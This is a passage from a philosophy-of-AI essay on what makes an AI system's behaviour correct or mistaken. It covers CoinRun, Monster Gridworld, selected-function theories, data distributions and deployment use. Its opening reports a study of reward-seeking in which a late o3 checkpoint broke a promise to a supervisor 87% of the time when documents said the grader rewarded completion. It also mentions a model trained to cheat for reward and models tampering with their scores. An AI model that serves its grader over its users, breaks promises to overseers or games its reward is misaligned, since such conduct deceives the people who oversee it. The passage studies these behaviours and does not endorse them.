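A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. Without the swap, a model that believes its grader likes a certain style of code might write in that style because it infers that users like it too. The swap removes that explanation by making the grader and users disagree.

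The researchers began with style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and users or developers tended to grow during training. For pairs of authorities that didn't include the grader, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little.

They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it could not complete the task without it. Some documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty, and others described the reverse. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewards honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%.

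By these figures, the model either improved or deteriorated a great deal during training, depending on whether the fictional grader's or the fictional leadership's preferences set the standard. A broken promise counts as right when the authority wants completion, and a kept one counts as right when it wants honesty. On this scoring, the late checkpoint did what the grader wanted in 87% of cases under one set of documents and 91% under the other, for an average of 89%, up from 58% for the early checkpoint. The leadership always wanted the opposite, so its average fell from 42% to 11%.

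The grader in these documents was invented, so the percentages do not show whether or how o3's real reward code would have scored a broken promise. They also do not show how often a released model would break one. The documents may also have affected the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general, since both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting level.

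The measure seems sound. The team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure correctly identified which authority each version served. In another version, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, the gap on one feature of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

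It is less clear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That result comes from a course project on one model, but the o3 result also covers only one model. The kind of training may matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which might help test such arguments.

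If diversity does have this effect, the remedy that worked in CoinRun could make reward-seeking worse. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped because running right earned less reward there. No added example can make a policy of doing whatever the grader rewards earn less, provided the model judges the grader correctly, because the grader scores every training example. Højmark and colleagues make this point about training, and it applies equally to standards of correctness. Recorded scores can never count against a policy that correctly aims at high scores, and wherever the grader and the designers disagree, the reward code supports that policy.

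There is also evidence that attention to the grader helps a model earn reward. Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Judged by the reward, the intervention made the model worse, but its designers might reasonably consider the altered model an improvement, depending on what it did instead.

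The disagreement changes when nothing scores the model. Højmark and colleagues observe that without a grader, the approval a reward-seeking model has been tracking is "undefined". The model's designers may still care a great deal about what it does, but an engineer who accepts only the reward as a standard would have to write another grader before calling any of the model's behaviour a mistake.

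## Functions acquired through training

A model's training history stays the same after its grader is gone. Many philosophers who try to explain purposes in terms of natural facts think that some histories create standards of correctness, and the main naturalist answer to Kripke is based on this idea. If that answer works, the history that produced the CoinRun agent's behavior sets a standard by which the agent should have gone for the coin, whatever anyone wanted from it.

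### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to the selected effects theory, this is because pumping, unlike the noise, helped earlier animals survive and reproduce, which is part of the reason animals have hearts today. An effect is a thing's selected function if earlier effects of that kind explain why the thing exists or why some process kept it.

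The theory also explains how a thing can have a function it cannot perform. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, points out that a trait's function depends on its history, while its ability to perform the function depends on its present condition. A heart in cardiac arrest has the same ancestry as before, so its function is still to pump blood. Selected functions are therefore an attempt to provide an account of proper functioning that does not already assume a standard, which Boghossian's suggestion about normativity lacked.

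### How a hoverfly can break a rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, used selected functions to answer Kripke directly. Her main example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts after passing females. He doesn't follow the female but flies in a straight line to intercept her. Females cruise at a standard speed and males accelerate at a roughly constant rate, so the correct turn depends only on the angle φ of her image on his retina and the speed ω, in degrees per second, at which the image moves:

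$$\text{turn} = \varphi - \frac{\omega}{10} \pm 180^\circ$$

An image at 60° that moves at 100° per second calls for a turn of 130°, since 60 − 10 − 180 = −130.

The fly presumably has no representation of this formula, but Millikan argues that following it is one of the fly's purposes, because he inherited a mechanism that spread through the species partly by producing such turns. A blind male has no disposition to make them, but he shares the species' history, so the rule still applies to him and he can fail to follow it. Such purposes can also stop Kripke's regress of rules for interpreting rules, because nobody has to state or interpret a purpose that comes from a history of selection.

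Millikan also considers a hoverfly version of quus. Suppose no male ever met a female whose image crossed his retina in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. Then all the successful chases also fit the "quoverfly" rule, under which the male stays put in that range and otherwise turns as usual. Millikan replies that the exception doesn't help explain the successes, just as the redness of her fur-lined coat doesn't help explain why it keeps her warm. Even if every male had a blind spot for those speeds, staying put would not have helped any of their ancestors mate, so it would not be part of what the males are supposed to do.

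This reply assumes that the quoverfly rule is more complicated, and that this difference does not depend on how people choose to describe the rules. Millikan acknowledges that she relies on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. A sceptic can refuse to grant this distinction, as with Lewis's appeal to natural properties. The assumption matters less in CoinRun, where "seek the coin" and "run right" are both ordinary rules.

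Her distinction between proximal and distal rules is more useful there. The formula is a proximal rule, since it concerns only the image on the male's retina. Following it is a means of following a distal rule, "If you see a female, catch it". Males follow the proximal rule well but are bad at following the distal one, because they also chase pebbles and distant birds. A male that darts after a bird may turn exactly as the formula requires and have nothing wrong with him, but he still fails to catch a female, which is the purpose of the turn.

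The CoinRun agent seems to be in the same position. In training, it learned to respond to certain pictures by moving right, which was a means of touching the coin. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still followed the proximal rule of moving right but failed to follow the distal rule of touching the coin. So it can fail without any fault in its processors or code, and we don't have to say that its learned policy broke down.

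However, natural selection shaped the hoverfly's mechanism and not the agent's policy. Millikan allows for learned purposes. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid anything that tastes like soap, and so acquires a purpose that perhaps no rat has had before. But this purpose derives from the function of an inherited learning mechanism. A network's learning mechanism is a program that engineers wrote, so functions derived from it would presumably depend on what the engineers wrote it to do, and the standard would again be designer intent. Training alone could provide a standard only if training itself created functions.

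### Selection without reproduction

Garson's extension of the selected effects theory allows for functions acquired through training. Older versions give selected functions only to things that reproduce or get copied, a restriction Garson regards as arbitrary. On his theory, an activity is a trait's function if it caused the trait to reproduce more than its rivals in a population, or simply to outlast them.

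Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. If experimenters cover one eye of a newborn kitten for several months, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the other eye. Disuse alone cannot explain this, because the change does not occur when both eyes are covered. The synapses that serve the open eye apparently displace those that serve the covered eye. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses have acquired the function of carrying visual information, because they survived by carrying it.

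Critics objected that Garson's theory implies that rocks have functions too. On a beach, soft rocks erode and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock has malfunctioned when it crumbles. Garson first replied that the rocks do not form a population, since one rock's erosion has no effect on another's. Critics then imagined rocks grinding together in a tumbler. In 2024, Garson revised his definition so that members of a population must affect one another's prospects by using a common resource. This excludes the rocks, which do not use up anything that other rocks need.

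### What gradient descent keeps

Networks usually learn by gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single parameter *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². If *w* is now 1, the loss is 4. The computer calculates the gradient, which is −4, multiplies it by a small step size such as 0.1, and subtracts the result from *w*. It then stores 1.4 in place of 1, and the loss falls to 2.56. The computer never tried 0.6 or any other alternative, so it did not select 1.4 from among competing values.

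A parameter stays the same when small changes to it would not alter the loss. This can happen because it already has a good value or because it does not affect the output. So a parameter's survival through training does not show that it has a function.

Engineers can also train a network by random mutation. The computer might try 0.6, discard it because the loss rises to 5.76, then try 1.4 and keep it. This looks much more like selection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that a version of this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent when averaged over many runs, and that it does not require a population of networks. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) reports a more general result by Frank, that gradient descent and natural selection share the same mathematical form. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) concludes that gradient descent performs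 cumulative selection on a network's parameters, although it notes the objection that the gradient biases the variation instead of leaving it to chance.

These results establish that the processes produce similar changes, but a selected function depends on actual history. Random mutation produced rivals that lost, whereas gradient descent calculated which change to make without trying the alternatives. Garson denies that Hebb's rule, by which neurons that are active together strengthen their connection, creates functions by itself, because nothing competes. Gradient descent on a single parameter seems closer to Hebb's rule than to the competition among the kitten's synapses.

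The CoinRun agent more plausibly underwent selection. It tried different moves, and training made the ones that led to reward more likely. The probabilities of all possible moves for a given picture add up to 1, so one move can become more likely only if others become less likely. This process resembles trial-and-error learning, in which an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and repeats whichever brings food. Garson counts such learning as a source of functions.

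Another option is to drop the requirement of competition. The philosopher Nicholas Shea holds that learning from feedback creates functions when it stabilizes a behaviour because of the behaviour's effects. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) applies this view to language models, after conceding that it is "less clear" whether they undergo the right kind of selection. This seems reasonable, since a behaviour's effects can explain why a network has it whether or not there was competition.

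### Functions and goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) builds on Shea's view and argues that different kinds of training create different kinds of standard. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet receives the correct label for each picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin thinks such training gives a system functions but no goals.

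In reinforcement learning, an action affects the situations the system faces next. Q-learning, one such method, estimates how much reward will follow from each action. After each action, it moves the estimate towards the immediate reward plus a discounted value for the best next action. If a jump earns nothing but puts the player where the next move earns 10 points, then with a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate for the jump moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The system learns to jump because jumping makes later reward possible. Butlin holds that this gives the whole system a goal in a minimal sense, and that its actions are better or worse depending on how they contribute to reward over an episode.

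Butlin's account implies that the CoinRun agent still has a goal after its parameters stop changing, because the goal comes from its past. A network trained by supervised learning to copy the agent's every move would have no goal, and neither would one whose random starting values happened to match the agent's parameters exactly. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls a similar consequence for creatures without an evolutionary history "arguably bad", but Butlin accepts it. He also denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. By this reasoning, Gopher's "What's 6?" could be a failure of some function but not the pursuit of a wrong goal, though Shah and colleagues use "goal" more loosely than Butlin does.

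Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, finds a similar difference between two stages of a language model's training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a model that had learned only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that is what people would still write. The same answer would be a failure for a model that people had also trained to answer truthfully. Williams argues that next-word training would not have penalized a false but probable answer, whereas human raters mark false answers down because they are false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to identify a function directed at the world in next-word training.

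But raters can penalize only the falsehoods they notice. If feedback favours whatever convinces the evaluators, as in the experiment described in the International AI Safety Report, a model's history gives it the function of sounding right. A model trained in both stages may also have conflicting functions. Garson accepts such conflicts in biology, where the brain's reward system may have evolved to pursue food and then acquired the function of pursuing cocaine. They are a bigger problem for a standard meant to settle which answer is right, unless something determines which training stage takes priority.

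### Flies, dark specks and coins

*Making AI Intelligible* reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's 1990 complaint that functions do not settle exactly what a state represents. The usual example is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which have been flies. When it snaps at a drifting seed, it makes a mistake if its detector is for flies, but not if the detector is for small, dark, moving things.

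Philosophers who agree about why a state was selected can still disagree about its function or content. Williams, following Shea, holds that the frog's detector is for flies or nutritious objects, because the habit of snapping at dark things persisted only because those things tended to be flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also says that selection favoured the corresponding states in toads because they helped toads hunt flies, but gives their content as "small, dark, moving objects". In CoinRun, running right led both to coins and to the right-hand end of the level, so it is similarly unclear whether training preserved the behaviour for reaching coins or for reaching the end.

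The natural reply is that touching the coin caused the reward, and reaching the end of the level did not. Running right would have earned nothing if the researchers had removed the coins from the training levels, but just as much if they had removed only the end walls. On this view, the function of running right was to get coins, and the agent failed when it ran past one.

One objection is that nothing in the pictures, moves and rewards used to adjust the parameters showed that the coin triggered the reward. The coin and the end wall appeared together in the pictures shortly before the reward, so the visible pattern that shaped the parameters included the wall as much as the coin.

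This objection is right about what the agent learned to respond to, but a selected function depends on the effects that explain why a behaviour persisted. The frog's cue is a dark speck, but its habit persisted because it brought food. The wall may likewise have been the agent's cue, but reaching it earned no points. The causal reply therefore does support "seek the coin" over "run right".

It also seems to rule out "seek the coin at the right-hand end", because the coin's position made no difference to the points. But the position made no difference only because the reward code would have given points for a coin anywhere, so the relevant history includes what the code would have done in levels that never came up.

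The causal reply works less well against the proposal that the agent's behaviour is for getting points, which are causally closer to the parameters than the coin is. Touching the coin made the code add 10 points, and the points changed the parameters. Any other source of 10 points at the same moments would have had the same effect. Millikan does not have to choose between the coin and the points, because on her view a mechanism can have a chain of purposes in which each is a means to the next. An agent that runs past the coin fails to achieve either purpose.

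The two purposes differ when a model can get points by tampering with its score. Millikan counts a success as an exercise of competence only if it comes about in the way that explains past successes. A hoverfly that the wind happens to turn in the right direction has matched the rule by accident. If tampering was impossible in training, a model that later tampers gets its points in a way that played no part in its history, so we can say it has departed from what training kept. If tampering earned reward in training, it is part of that history, and the fault lies in the feedback.

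### From "kept" to "ought"

Even if history singles out the coin, the normativity condition requires more than an explanation of why the agent runs to the right. Millikan answers that purposes set standards. On her account, to mean addition by "plus" is to have adding as a purpose, and an answer is wrong if it fails that purpose. The purpose comes from human evolution together with the person's experience, and she leaves it to psychologists to work out how training in arithmetic produces it.

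Millikan notes that Kripke often seems troubled because nothing before Jones's mind justifies her answer, and says that she will not try to solve that problem. Her theory can therefore meet the normativity condition as Boghossian reads it, because it specifies when an answer is correct, but not as Ginsborg reads it. For networks, Boghossian's reading is probably enough.

The resulting "ought" implies very little, though. Millikan stresses that fulfilling a biological purpose can be bad for an animal. A rat that falls ill after eating corn acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, even if it will starve without corn. Garson writes that normativity in his sense "has nothing to do with values or ethics" and means only that a thing can have a function it cannot perform.

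Some critics doubt that history supplies even this much. Tim Lewens observed that the arguments for selected functions apply equally well to the way currents sort pebbles by size along a beach, and concluded that no principled distinction separates genuine functions from "as-if" ones. Garson's requirement of a common resource excludes the pebbles and fits the way biologists talk, but it is hard to see why competition for a resource would make what happened in the past determine what should happen now. Ginsborg's point about salt applies here too, because a thing that behaves differently from its predecessors is not obviously failing.

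A defender can reply that Kripke asked for a standard from which behaviour can diverge, and that the agent's training history provides one. This standard helps with diagnosis because it separates what the agent's behaviour achieved in training from what it achieves now. But it gives nobody a reason to want the agent to meet it. If researchers had rewarded an agent for avoiding coins, avoiding them would be its function and touching one would be a failure. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* objects that present use matters more than history. Someone who now used that agent to collect coins would call touching one a success.

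## The data distribution as the standard

To find out whether a network generalizes well, engineers usually hold back some of the data during training and test the network on it afterwards. They seldom study the network's history or its designers' intentions. In testing this way, they assume that the data come from some source, such as a program that generates game levels or the hospitals that supply X-rays. The practice also suggests a standard of correctness, on which the right output for an input is the one the source would give. This standard would cover inputs nobody has seen, as long as they come from the same source.

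### The best output for an input

Statisticians describe a source by its distribution, which gives the probability of every pair of an input *x* and an output *y*. From this they calculate the conditional probability of *y* given *x*, or how often *y* goes with that input:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)}$$

On the statistical view, the right output is the one with the lowest expected loss, which depends on the loss assigned to each kind of mistake as well as on the probabilities. Suppose that 10% of the patients whose X-rays look a certain way have pneumonia. If both kinds of mistake have a loss of 1, answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 0.1 and answering "pneumonia" has an expected loss of 0.9, so "healthy" is the better answer. If missing a case has a loss of 20 instead, the expected loss of "healthy" rises to 2, and "pneumonia" becomes the better answer. In reinforcement learning,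 the counterpart of the right output is the policy that earns the most reward on average.

A network can meet the distribution's standard and still give a false answer, because the standard requires only the output with the lowest expected loss. If both mistakes count equally, the best predictor answers "healthy" for all these patients and is wrong about one in ten. Buda and colleagues call this remaining error the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, since it comes from factors that the input does not reveal.

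### Inputs that the source never produces

A simplified version of CoinRun shows what happens at inputs with probability zero. In each level, the coin is at the left or right end, a wall is at the left or right end, and the player chooses which end to run to. Reaching the coin earns 1 point.

| Coin | Wall | Levels if they always coincide | Levels if they part in 2 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 50 | 49 |
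| Right | Right | 50 | 49 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 1 |

If the coin and the wall always coincide, levels where they are apart have a probability of zero, and the formula for the conditional probability divides zero by zero. What a policy does in those levels doesn't affect its average reward. It can run to the coin, run to the wall or stand still there and still earn the maximum average of 1 point per level, so the distribution permits all three behaviors.

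If the coin and the wall are in different places in 2 of 100 levels, running to the coin earns 1 point on average and running to the wall earns 0.98. The distribution now favours the coin, although the proof by Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that training can miss such a small difference.

A finite sample may not reveal which of the two distributions it came from. A source that separates the coin and the wall in 2% of levels has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of producing 100 levels in which they always coincide. In CoinRun, an engineer can check by reading the code that generates the levels. Photographs and conversations have no such code, and many different distributions fit any finite set of examples, just as many functions fit Jones's past sums. Photographs also hardly ever repeat exactly, so anyone estimating a conditional probability has to decide which pictures count as similar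 and group them.

The Monster Gridworld experiment is closer to the case where the two cues sometimes differ. Shah and colleagues used a 14-by-14 board with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Agents gained 1 point for an apple, lost 1 point for meeting a monster without a shield, and got nothing for picking up a shield. Yet agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after they had destroyed the monsters.

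Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on episodes of 100 or 200 steps picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for at least 3 billion steps, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each, so the pattern does not depend on one unlucky run.

They note that the information needed to tell the two goals apart "is present during training". The agents earned points for the apples they ate and never for a shield. If a board without monsters has any probability above zero in 25-step episodes, the training distribution already implies that an agent on such a board should go for the apples. The statistical view is at its best here, because the rewards and training episodes alone are enough to identify a fault in the agents' behaviour in a new setting.

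But the agents partly create their own data. Agents clear the board by destroying the monsters, so a skilful agent with enough time often reaches an empty board, while a clumsy one rarely does. The probability of an empty board therefore depends on the game, the policy and the episode length. Anyone who appeals to "the" distribution has to say which policy and length they mean.

### Assuming that the relationship stays the same

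To apply a training distribution to a new setting, people often assume that some inputs become more or less common but that the right output for each input stays the same:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = p_{\text{train}}(x)\,p(y \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{new}}(x,y) = p_{\text{new}}(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Statisticians call a change of this kind covariate shift and assume that *p*(*y* | *x*) stays fixed. The assumption works well in Monster Gridworld, where apples earn points on an empty board whether such boards are rare or common. It does not help in CoinRun when the coin and the wall coincided in every training level, because there is no earlier value of *p*(*y* | *x*) to keep fixed for levels where they are apart. The rule that rewards the coin stays the same when the coin moves, but a rule that rewarded the wall would also stay the same.

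The assumption can also be false. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that learned to schedule a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the system keeps booking restaurants. If the input is only her request to see a friend, the right output for the same input has changed. If the input includes the state of the pandemic, the system is receiving a kind of input that had zero probability in training. Engineers can describe the case either way, but under neither description does the training distribution imply that booking a restaurant is now a mistake, because that depends on what she wants now.

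Barman, Naim and Asher make this point in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (October 2026). Their sceptic asks what justifies the assumption that a new domain has the same distribution as the sample from the old one. The old sample cannot justify it, since the assumption is about data from elsewhere. Collecting labelled examples in the new setting is often sensible, but whoever labels them needs a standard for choosing the labels.

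A defender of the statistical view can give up frequencies and ask what the source *would* have given for the new input. This is most plausible when the source is a person. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an assistant learns to book flights from a customer's past choices. Those choices are equally consistent with her disliking high prices and night flights and with her liking both. The assistant adopts the second hypothesis and books the worst flight on a new list. Presumably there is a fact about which flight she would have chosen, and by that standard the assistant chose wrongly. But her dispositions can include mistakes, as Jones's can. If she would have clicked on the wrong flight because she was tired, a perfect copy of her would click on it too.

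People can also disagree about which distribution should be the standard. Buda and colleagues discuss a system that sorts faces by gender, trained only on men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. Classifying a man with feminine features as a woman would fit that sample but be wrong about the world. They add that designers who consider the real distribution unfair may prefer an ideal one. Choosing between the sample, the world and the ideal means deciding what the system is for, which the distributions don't determine.

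### Patterns that people cannot see

Even if everyone agrees on the source and it gives an input some probability, the answer it implies can still differ from what people call correct. The best-known cases started with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network go wrong. In one, a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon with high confidence after a change too small for people to see.

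Many researchers regarded such failures as flaws in the networks. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the networks were using real patterns in the data. They defined a feature as a mapping *f* from pictures to numbers, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, let *y* be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ of small changes:

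$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that is not robust helps with ordinary pictures, but somebody can reverse it with a change that people hardly notice.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist using the training pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of object. For each picture, they chose a new class at random, altered the picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the labels seemed meaningless to a person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with the ordinary labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training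 and 10% for guessing.

In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, which would have been unlikely unless the invisible patterns also predicted the labels of ordinary pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a "*human* phenomenon", because people chose the notion of similarity by which the altered picture counts as the same. A tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

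The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that networks may detect features that are "predictively useful, though inscrutable to humans". In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), he went further and argued that a network's output on an adversarial example may be correct. Networks can predict how proteins fold better than experts can, perhaps by using patterns too intricate for people to understand, and it would be odd for science to reject such patterns for that reason.

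The argument is persuasive that the data distribution supports using the invisible cat pattern on ordinary pictures, but less persuasive that it supports the answer "cat" on an adversarial one. In ordinary pictures, the pattern and the visible shape of a cat usually occur together. An adversarial picture combines the pattern with the shape of a dog, much as moving the coin separated two cues that had coincided. If the source hardly ever produces that combination, its frequencies give little reason to prefer either answer. And if we ask what answer the source would have given, the people who label photographs would have called this picture a dog.

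Later work also suggests that the 2019 explanation covers only some adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) checked whether pictures that fooled one network also affected four others, trained in the same way from different starting values. An alteration that affected the others had probably changed a pattern in the data, while one that did not had probably exploited a blind spot in the one network. When the researchers applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the network kept its false answer for typical adversarial pictures about 95% of the time, but returned to its original answer for about 86% of those chosen not to affect the other networks. No pattern in the data supports the blind spots, so the distribution gives no reason to excuse them. Crawford and colleagues expect most real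 cases to lie between these extremes.

Invisible patterns can also mislead a network about unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard network with one trained to resist small changes, using 50,000 labelled photographs. The resistant network alone classified 4.3% of them correctly, and the standard network alone classified 10% correctly. Removing fine detail from the 4.3% corrected the standard network's answer in almost a third of cases. Selection may explain part of this recovery, because the standard network had got all of these pictures wrong and its score could only rise. The fine patterns helped more often than they hurt.

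Whether a network should rely on fragile patterns depends on where people will use it. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the 2019 test on five sets of medical images and also trained networks to ignore these patterns. On one set of tissue images, this training reduced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on ordinary test images. On images with added noise, blur and similar faults, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. The results were similar in three of the other four sets. The faults were artificial, so images from a different hospital might give different results. But which network is more accurate depends on the distribution, and Mouton and colleagues say the choice between them should depend on the expected use.

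### Shortcuts and popular mistakes

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the labels but that people consider irrelevant, like the snow behind the wolves. Shah and colleagues collect several medical cases from earlier research. One program was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another was more likely to diagnose pneumonia if the X-ray came from a hospital with sicker patients.

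Ignoring the hospital would have been the mistake by the distribution's standard. Suppose that 30% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and 3% of those from another, and that a patient at each has lungs with an appearance twice as common with pneumonia as without it. The probability of pneumonia is then about 46% for the first patient and 6% for the second. A predictor that uses only the appearance of the lungs must give both patients the same probability, so it will do worse on average than one that also uses the hospital.

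Doctors also consider how common a disease is among their patients, so using such information is not always an error. People object because they wanted a second opinion based on the lungs, or because they want to use the program in a third hospital, where the old relationship may not hold. A third hospital changes the distribution, and the program can be wrong by the standard of the new one. But if people wanted an opinion based on the lungs, the program fails their purpose even at the hospitals that supplied the data.

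Language models trained to predict text raise the problem in another form, because people often write things that are false. Suppose that when writers mention how much of their brains people use, 60% repeat the myth that it is ten percent and 40% correctly say that it is all of it. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 60% and 40% receives an average penalty of about 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that gives the myth 10% and the truth 90% receives about 1.42, so the more truthful model is the worse predictor.

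A defender can correctly reply that whether the myth or the truth is the best continuation depends on the context. After the opening of a neurology textbook, for example, the true statement is much more likely. But the distribution doesn't determine which context is the right one for answering a user's question.

### Sums longer than any in training

In arithmetic, the right answer for a new input seems beyond dispute. Barman, Naim and Asher use arithmetic to test whether language models can extend a rule to new kinds of input. In one experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, they trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It correctly answered 76.12% of new sums of that length, but none with 21 to 24 digits. When they added markers showing which digits belonged in the same column, it correctly answered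 91.80% of sums with up to 20 digits, 72.85% with 21 or 22 digits and 34.20% with 23 or 24.

The markers contained no instructions for carrying, and the examples came from the same distribution of sums, but the markers still changed how the model extended those examples. The model's incorrect answers to longer sums are wrong because the intended rule was addition. The distribution cannot be the standard that makes them wrong, because it gives longer sums a probability of zero.

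In their main experiments, Barman and colleagues gave ten language models the rule or asked them to state it. In one set of 500 geometry problems, they supplied a criterion, such as one for whether three points lie on a line, and asked whether it held. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the problems and "no" for the other half. They also checked the working behind every correct answer the models gave.

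| Model | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound working |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2% | 37.2% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.2% | 3.4% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.8% | 0.2% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Another experiment used 214 pairs of school word problems. A model wrote a formula for one problem in each pair, such as (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d* for a farmer who eats some eggs, bakes with others and sells the rest. It then applied its formula to the other problem, which had a different story and different numbers. Qwen3-32B answered 86.9% of these second problems correctly, but only 43.5% when the largest number had 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. The errors on large numbers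 probably came more from the arithmetic than from the formula, because Qwen3-32B did only slightly better, at 45.3%, when it received the same quantities and solved the problems directly.

The researchers also gave models a procedure for addition and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% with 5-digit numbers to 39% with 35-digit numbers. Even at 5 digits, only 24 of its 90 correct sums came with a correct record. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the right total of 96,460, although its recorded steps led to 100,000. Judged by its totals, the model was adding, but it was not following the procedure it had been given.

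These ten models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the researchers switched off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning, so the results do not show what AI systems in general can do. But they support the paper's practical advice to check whether a model keeps applying a rule as the inputs grow, and to check its working as well as its answers.

However, the tests cannot also supply the standard. Barman and colleagues restrict them to settings "where the intended extension can be specified independently" of the data. They can mark a 35-digit sum wrong because they already know that the rule is addition. They propose that models should learn to form general formulas and apply procedures repeatedly. This might well make models more reliable, but it does not answer Kripke's sceptic, who can reinterpret the minus sign in a formula as easily as the word "count".

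### Where the source has authority

The data distribution only partly meets the extensionality condition. It determines a best output, apart from ties, for every input to which the source gives some probability, including a great many that no one has seen. But claims of goal misgeneralization often concern inputs outside that range, where the standard needs either an assumption about what stays the same or a rule that doesn't come from the distribution.

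If the data distribution is the standard, the network can be wrong, since it can depart from the best output on any number of inputs, but the source of the data cannot. If a hospital consistently records one kind of harmless scar as pneumonia, the best predictor of the hospital's records will do the same. Engineers correct labels when they find mistakes of this kind, so they must be judging the source by some further standard, such as what is wrong with the patients.

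As for the normativity condition, a distribution describes which outputs go with which inputs. Whether anyone has a reason to want a network to match it depends on what they are doing. A researcher studying popular beliefs might want a model to continue a sentence about the brain with the myth that we use only ten percent of it, because that is what people write. A student using the same model to revise for a biology exam would want the truth.

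## Downstream use and shared practice as the standard

The student revising for her exam judges the model by what she is using it for. People could judge any system this way, whatever its data, its training or its designers' plans. This standard would suit language models well, because people train them on one task and use them for many others.

### Deployment functions

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Iwan Williams, who also came up with the example of Poland moving its capital, argues that present use matters more than training history for what an AI model's internal states represent. He presented the paper at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's annual meeting in July 2026. An influential approach explains what these states represent by selected functions, or by other functions that come from a system's past. Williams proposes "deployment functions"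 instead.

An AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A component gets its function from the way it helps the system do that thing, regardless of how it got there. On this account, the minerals in Roman concrete would have had the same function if they had ended up there by accident.

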